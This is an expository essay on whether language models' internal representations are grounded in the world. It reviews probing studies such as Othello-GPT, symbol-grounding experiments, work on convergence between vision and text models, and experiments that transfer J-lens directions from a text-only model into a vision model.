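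In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could use such structure. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick used text characters to draw small worlds as grids, in which the position of a special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". They gave the models the right words for a few grids and asked about others. Smaller models failed, but GPT-3 could generalise to new grids and related words, and its mistakes were intuitive. It could do the same with colour words and their numerical codes.

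GPT-3's most interesting success was with grid worlds that the researchers had rotated. If north moves to the right-hand side of a grid, every other direction has to move with it. A model could work out the other directions from a few examples if it had learned how directions relate to each other, but not if it had only memorised that maps put north at the top. GPT-3 seems to have learned these relations, but it still needed the examples to establish which way was north, and the worlds consisted of text.

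### Maps and board games

The idea that maps can be recovered from text is older than large language models. Latent Semantic Analysis is an early method that builds a vector for each word based on which words occur together. According to *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024), researchers used it to get an accurate map of the United States from the vectors for its cities, even though the texts did not fully spell out the map. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the vectors of Llama 2, a much larger model. These probes show that the model has the information for a map, but they can't show that it uses one.

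The best-known experiment that tests for use involves the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, written as the names of squares. The model never received a board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's vectors whether each square was empty, black or white at each point in the game, and the probes succeeded. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses this experiment as its main example of probing.

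Li and colleagues then changed the vectors so that a probe would read a disc as the opposite colour. The model started to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board, which shows that its predictions depend on its record of the board. This comes close to meeting all of Harding's criteria. The vectors carry information about the board, the model uses that information, and the vectors can be wrong, since after the change they describe a different board from the one the moves produced.

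However, a list of moves completely determines the position in Othello, so any state that tracks the board also tracks a property of the list. No further experiment on the same model could distinguish the two. Game positions seem to be abstract things that don't need a physical board, so a model that tracks one would have as much contact with it as anyone could. The same argument doesn't apply to dogs, because they are physical.

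### From a scene to a word

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how a connection between words and their surroundings forms during training. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of young children's conversations, which include both speech and notes on what is happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. At first, the two tokens for "book" were as different to the model as "book" and "horse", so it had to learn that they went together.

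In the test, a model might receive a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this", and have to predict the next word. In the control condition, the note mentioned something else, such as a toy. The researchers tested 100 common nouns in ten contexts each and compared every matching note with 99 mismatched ones. They measured surprisal, the −log *p* error that pre-training reduces, which is low when the model gives a word a high probability.

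As training progressed, matching notes increasingly raised the probability that the models gave to the spoken words, while mismatched notes did not. At first, the size of this effect depended on how often a word's two tokens had appeared near each other. That dependence later weakened while the effect kept growing, so the effect didn't come only from learning which tokens occurred together. It appeared in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2, but was almost absent in an older design, the LSTM.

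The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible. A transformer contains many attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some heads in the middle layers carried information from the word in the note to the point where the model was about to predict its spoken counterpart. The model uses these heads, since switching them off late in training raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads at random left it at 4.76.

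In this version of the experiment, the "surroundings" were more text. Wu and colleagues accept that it can be read as a study of how models bind symbols to each other, and that only a connection to things in the world would answer Harnad. They therefore repeated it with dialogues about photographs. DINOv2, a vision system trained only on images, turned each photograph into vectors, which replaced the notes. For the mismatched condition, they used an image generator to replace the relevant object in the photograph. The effect was somewhat smaller but still clear. Switching off heads that drew mainly on the part of the picture showing the object raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off other heads raised it to 8.11.

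This links the word "dog" to dogs without relying on anyone's description of them. The nearest cause of the model's representation is now a photograph instead of a word, but the distality problem remains, since the model might represent a pattern in the photograph and not an animal.

### Do text and vision models converge?

If text-only models learn how the world is arranged, their vectors might resemble those of models that learn from pictures. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes an early sign of this resemblance. In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues trained a single linear map from a vision model's vectors to a language model's input vectors, without changing either model. Together, the two models could then caption images and answer questions about them. A linear map can do little more than rotate and stretch a space, so much of what they needed must already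 have been in the two models.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on one way of representing the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, a picture of a dog and a sentence about a dog would be two shadows of the same animal.

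Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures that a vision model places nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten captions that a language model places nearest. If three of the ten pictures belong to three of the ten captions, the score is 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, got 0.135 in the original set-up, so the two models agreed on average on between one and two neighbours out of ten.

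Koepke and colleagues argue that a set of 1,024 pictures is too small to reveal much about whether vision and language models agree. The nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car might be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures to choose from, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two no longer agree even though both matches are good.

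| Models compared | Number of items | Overlap among nearest neighbours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and text, Wikipedia captions | 1,024 | 0.135 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Vision and text, larger image collection | 15 million | 0.008 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Two vision or two text models | 1 or 15 million | 0.35 to 0.62 | Koepke and colleagues |

When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, the agreement between vision and text stayed stable however large the collection was. The models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

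Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words to test whether language and vision models differed because captions leave out details. Longer captions made the two kinds of model more similar in their representations, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, well below the similarity between two vision models. Different language models represented the details in very similar ways, as did different vision models, but the two groups organised them differently.

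*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to the hypothesis. With clean and informative captions, scores for agreement between vision and language models were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues had found that, with the original captions, better language models no longer agreed more with vision models when the models were recent. But among the 21 language models that Herbst and colleagues tested, agreement with a vision model was correlated with the score on a test of general knowledge, at 0.66 for detailed captions and 0.46 for the original ones. Agreement was not significantly correlated with skill at mathematics, as one might expect if the models share knowledge of what things are like. Herbst and colleagues also used sets of 1,024 pictures, however, so their results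 are compatible with the view that only the coarse arrangement is shared.

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random parameters scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Some similarity therefore comes from the networks' common design. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question the original claim by adjusting the scores for the similarity expected by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), summarising the result in *From Plato to Aristotle*, write that after this adjustment larger models still have more neighbours in common, but a measure of similarity between whole spaces no longer rises much with model size.

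Even complete agreement between models would not settle the content of their representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this point by connecting the hypothesis with the disjunction problem. Two models could agree because both learned a correlation that happens to hold in their training data, just as two people could both mistake foxes for dogs at dusk.

### Moving a word into a picture

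Similarity between two models' representation spaces doesn't show that either model uses the similar parts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) test for such use by adding a vector from a text-only model to a model that processes images.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in work on Anthropic's Claude models. For any word, the J-lens finds the direction in which pushing a model's vectors makes that word more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose *u* is the direction that raises the score of "elephant" at the last layer, and *J* is a table of how small changes at an earlier layer affect the last one, averaged over many contexts. Then *v* = *J*ᵀ*u* is the corresponding direction at the earlier layer, and a small push *δ* there changes the word's score by roughly *v* · *δ*. Because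 the J-lens identifies a state by its effect on the model's output, it includes a test of use that ordinary probes lack.

Murphy and Brostow calculated such directions for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, and for Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. The two models use different coordinates, so the researchers looked for a rotation that would align the models' directions for 1,446 words, leaving out the words they planned to test. They then subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to Qwen's vectors for a photograph of a dog, after which Qwen reported an elephant.

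The effect of the change was also usually local. When researchers gave Qwen a picture of two dogs side by side and altered only one half, it named the new animal in that half alone in 92 per cent of tests. The tests used several language models and 24 pairs of objects.

| What the researchers did | How often Qwen named the new object in that half only |
|---|---|
| Added Qwen's own direction | 100% |
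| Added a language model's rotated direction | 92% |
| Put in a real photograph of the object | 90% |
| Changed nothing | 0.05% |
| Added a direction after fitting the rotation to mismatched words | 0% |

Murphy and Brostow tried the same vectors on other pictures to test whether the added vector simply makes the model say "elephant" whatever the picture shows. The vectors worked in 38 per cent of tests when the picture showed something unrelated and in 26 per cent when it was plain grey, so they do force the word to some extent, but not enough to account for the main result. When questions asked about an object's visible features without naming the object, Qwen's answers also shifted to fit the new object in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent without the vector.

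Simple statistics again explain part of the success. Vectors from GloVe, an older method based on which words occur together, worked in 51 per cent of tests across whole pictures, compared with 87 per cent for the rotated directions.

Qwen has learned from pictures paired with text, which might be why its vectors resemble Llama's. The researchers therefore tested 19 image classifiers that had learned, without any text, only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Adding a language model's rotated direction raised the odds of the right category about twentyfold. On the logarithmic scale the researchers use, this is only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of the rise also went to related categories. The right category came out ahead of all the related ones in 47 per cent of tests, against the 29 per cent expected by chance.

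The classifiers were not trained on text, but people had chosen their categories and labelled their photographs. Murphy and Brostow examined vision models trained without labels. With the J-lens, they found no such agreement between these models and language models, although they did find it with more ordinary comparisons. So the agreement may come partly from the categories people use, which appear in both labels and text, and not only from the animals and objects themselves.

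These experiments are the best evidence so far that a text-only model organises its states for dogs and elephants in a way that would suit a system dealing with pictures of them. They don't show that Llama's states are about the animals. Researchers supplied the rotation, using words whose meanings they already knew, and Llama's training never rewarded it for getting a picture right. On function-based theories, a state's content depends on what the state is for, which we can't determine from its fit with pictures.

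### Are any of these states amodal?

Comparing languages is one way to test whether an internal state is tied to a particular word. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers described a feature, or recurring pattern of activity, inside Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to photographs of it. When they strengthened the feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge. In 2025 they reported that a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared some features across English, French and Chinese when finding the opposite of "small".

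It would be strange to say such features are about an English word. The bridge feature isn't specific to text or vision, so it looks like a good candidate for an amodal symbol, though it might instead be multimodal because it responds to both. Haimovici complained that this kind of test can't distinguish the two. Claude 3 Sonnet was also trained on images, so the feature can't show what text alone provides.

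Models may not share all their representations across languages. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning in eight languages. On one sub-task, GPT-4o passed 26.9 per cent of cases in Korean, 1.9 per cent in English and none in Spanish. If GPT-4o solved these problems with a single spatial representation for every language, its results would probably be more even, though the language of a question might also affect how well it followed the instructions.

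The J-lens identifies a state by the word that the state makes more likely, and Murphy and Brostow mostly tested words that consist of a single token. The method could therefore miss states for which people have no word. It also can't distinguish a state about dogs from a state about the word "dog", because either would make the model more likely to write "dog".

The vectors of a text-only model only partly fit Barsalou's definition of an amodal symbol. Their coordinates are arbitrary, which is why Murphy and Brostow needed a rotation to map one model's vectors onto another's. But the vectors for colours preserve some of the similarities between the colours, so the relations among vectors are not arbitrary. Barsalou expected perceptual symbols to preserve such similarities, although no perceptual state produced these vectors. They therefore differ from both Fodor's DOG and Prinz's proxytypes.

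### What do images and actions add?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using human ratings from two surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Some ratings had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others concerned the senses or movement, such as how much people experience a thing by sight or smell, or how much it involves the hands. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to PolyU, the lead researcher's university in Hong Kong.

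The models' ratings matched people's most closely on features that don't involve the body, less closely on sensory features, and least closely on motor features. Models trained on images came closer to people on visual features. Commercial models differ in many ways besides whether they were trained on images, so comparing them can't by itself isolate the effect of the images, but the fact that the improvement appeared on visual features is some evidence that the images caused it.

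The study by Xu and colleagues shows that text conveys some kinds of knowledge much better than others, and conveys knowledge of movement worst. However, the study measured models' outputs rather than their internal states. A poor rating doesn't show that a model's words fail to refer, just as a blind person's mistakes about colour don't show that their colour words fail to refer.

Training on images doesn't always bring a model's representations of text and images closer together. In Herbst and colleagues' tests, the representations of separately trained vision and text models matched better than those of CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together. A newer jointly trained system, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, did better than either. Murphy and Brostow also took directions from four language models for their tests on whole pictures. The three text-only models succeeded in 91 per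 cent of tests, but the average for all four was 87 per cent. The fourth, Gemma 3 12B, was also trained on images, and it must have succeeded in only about 75 per cent if each model had the same number of tests. Training on images gave this model no advantage, but it is only one model, and the Gemma models were unusual in other comparisons too.

None of these experiments trained a model to act on objects. The models differed most from people on the motor features, where one would most expect such training to help.
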